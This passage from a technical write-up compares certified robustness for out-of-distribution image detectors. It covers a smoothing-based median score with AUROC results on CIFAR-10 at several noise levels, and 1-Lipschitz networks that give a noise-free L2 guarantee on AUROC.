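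The median part of ROSS could in principle have an L2 certificate. At the threshold $S_{95}$, that certificate would also cover ROSS's decisions, because they depend only on the median. A guaranteed AUROC would also need a lower limit on $m$, since the bonus grows without bound as $m$ approaches zero. But 25 noisy copies are far too few for a useful radius. With 99.9% confidence, the highest of 25 scores is a valid upper bound only up to an L2 distance of about 0.07, while even the weakest attack in the table can move an image by 0.43.

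More copies would help only up to a point, and more noise worsens ordinary detection. The next table shows the AUROC of ROSS with the GEN score on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels, again with altered outliers.

| Noise level | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

At a noise level of 0.25, the attack barely changes the AUROC, but the detector is already close to chance without it. A useful certificate at an L2 radius of 1.0 would probably need at least that much noise.

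### L2 guarantees without noise

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid noise by building the limit into the network. Every layer either preserves or shrinks the L2 distance between two inputs, so the final score can't change by more than the length of the perturbation. The ceiling for an outlier is simply $S(x) + \epsilon$, and the guaranteed AUROC at radius $\epsilon$ is

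$$\Pr\big(S(x_{\text{in}}) > S(x_{\text{out}}) + \epsilon\big).$$

If an in-distribution image scores 0.5 and an outlier scores −2.0, no attack on the outlier with an L2 budget below 2.5 can reverse their order. This calculation takes no more compute than an ordinary AUROC and involves no sampling.

The network learns to estimate how far an input lies inside or outside the region that contains the training data. It needs no outlier dataset. Instead, training moves random noise towards the network's current estimate of the region's boundary and teaches the network to separate the resulting points from real data. Béthune and colleagues describe the detector as competitive with other methods that learn from a single class, and much more robust.

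The guarantee holds even if training goes badly, because it follows from the design of the layers. But an L2 guarantee at radius 1.0 is only useful if most in-distribution images score at least 1.0 higher than most outliers. A network whose score can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance may not separate the scores that far when the two kinds of image look alike.
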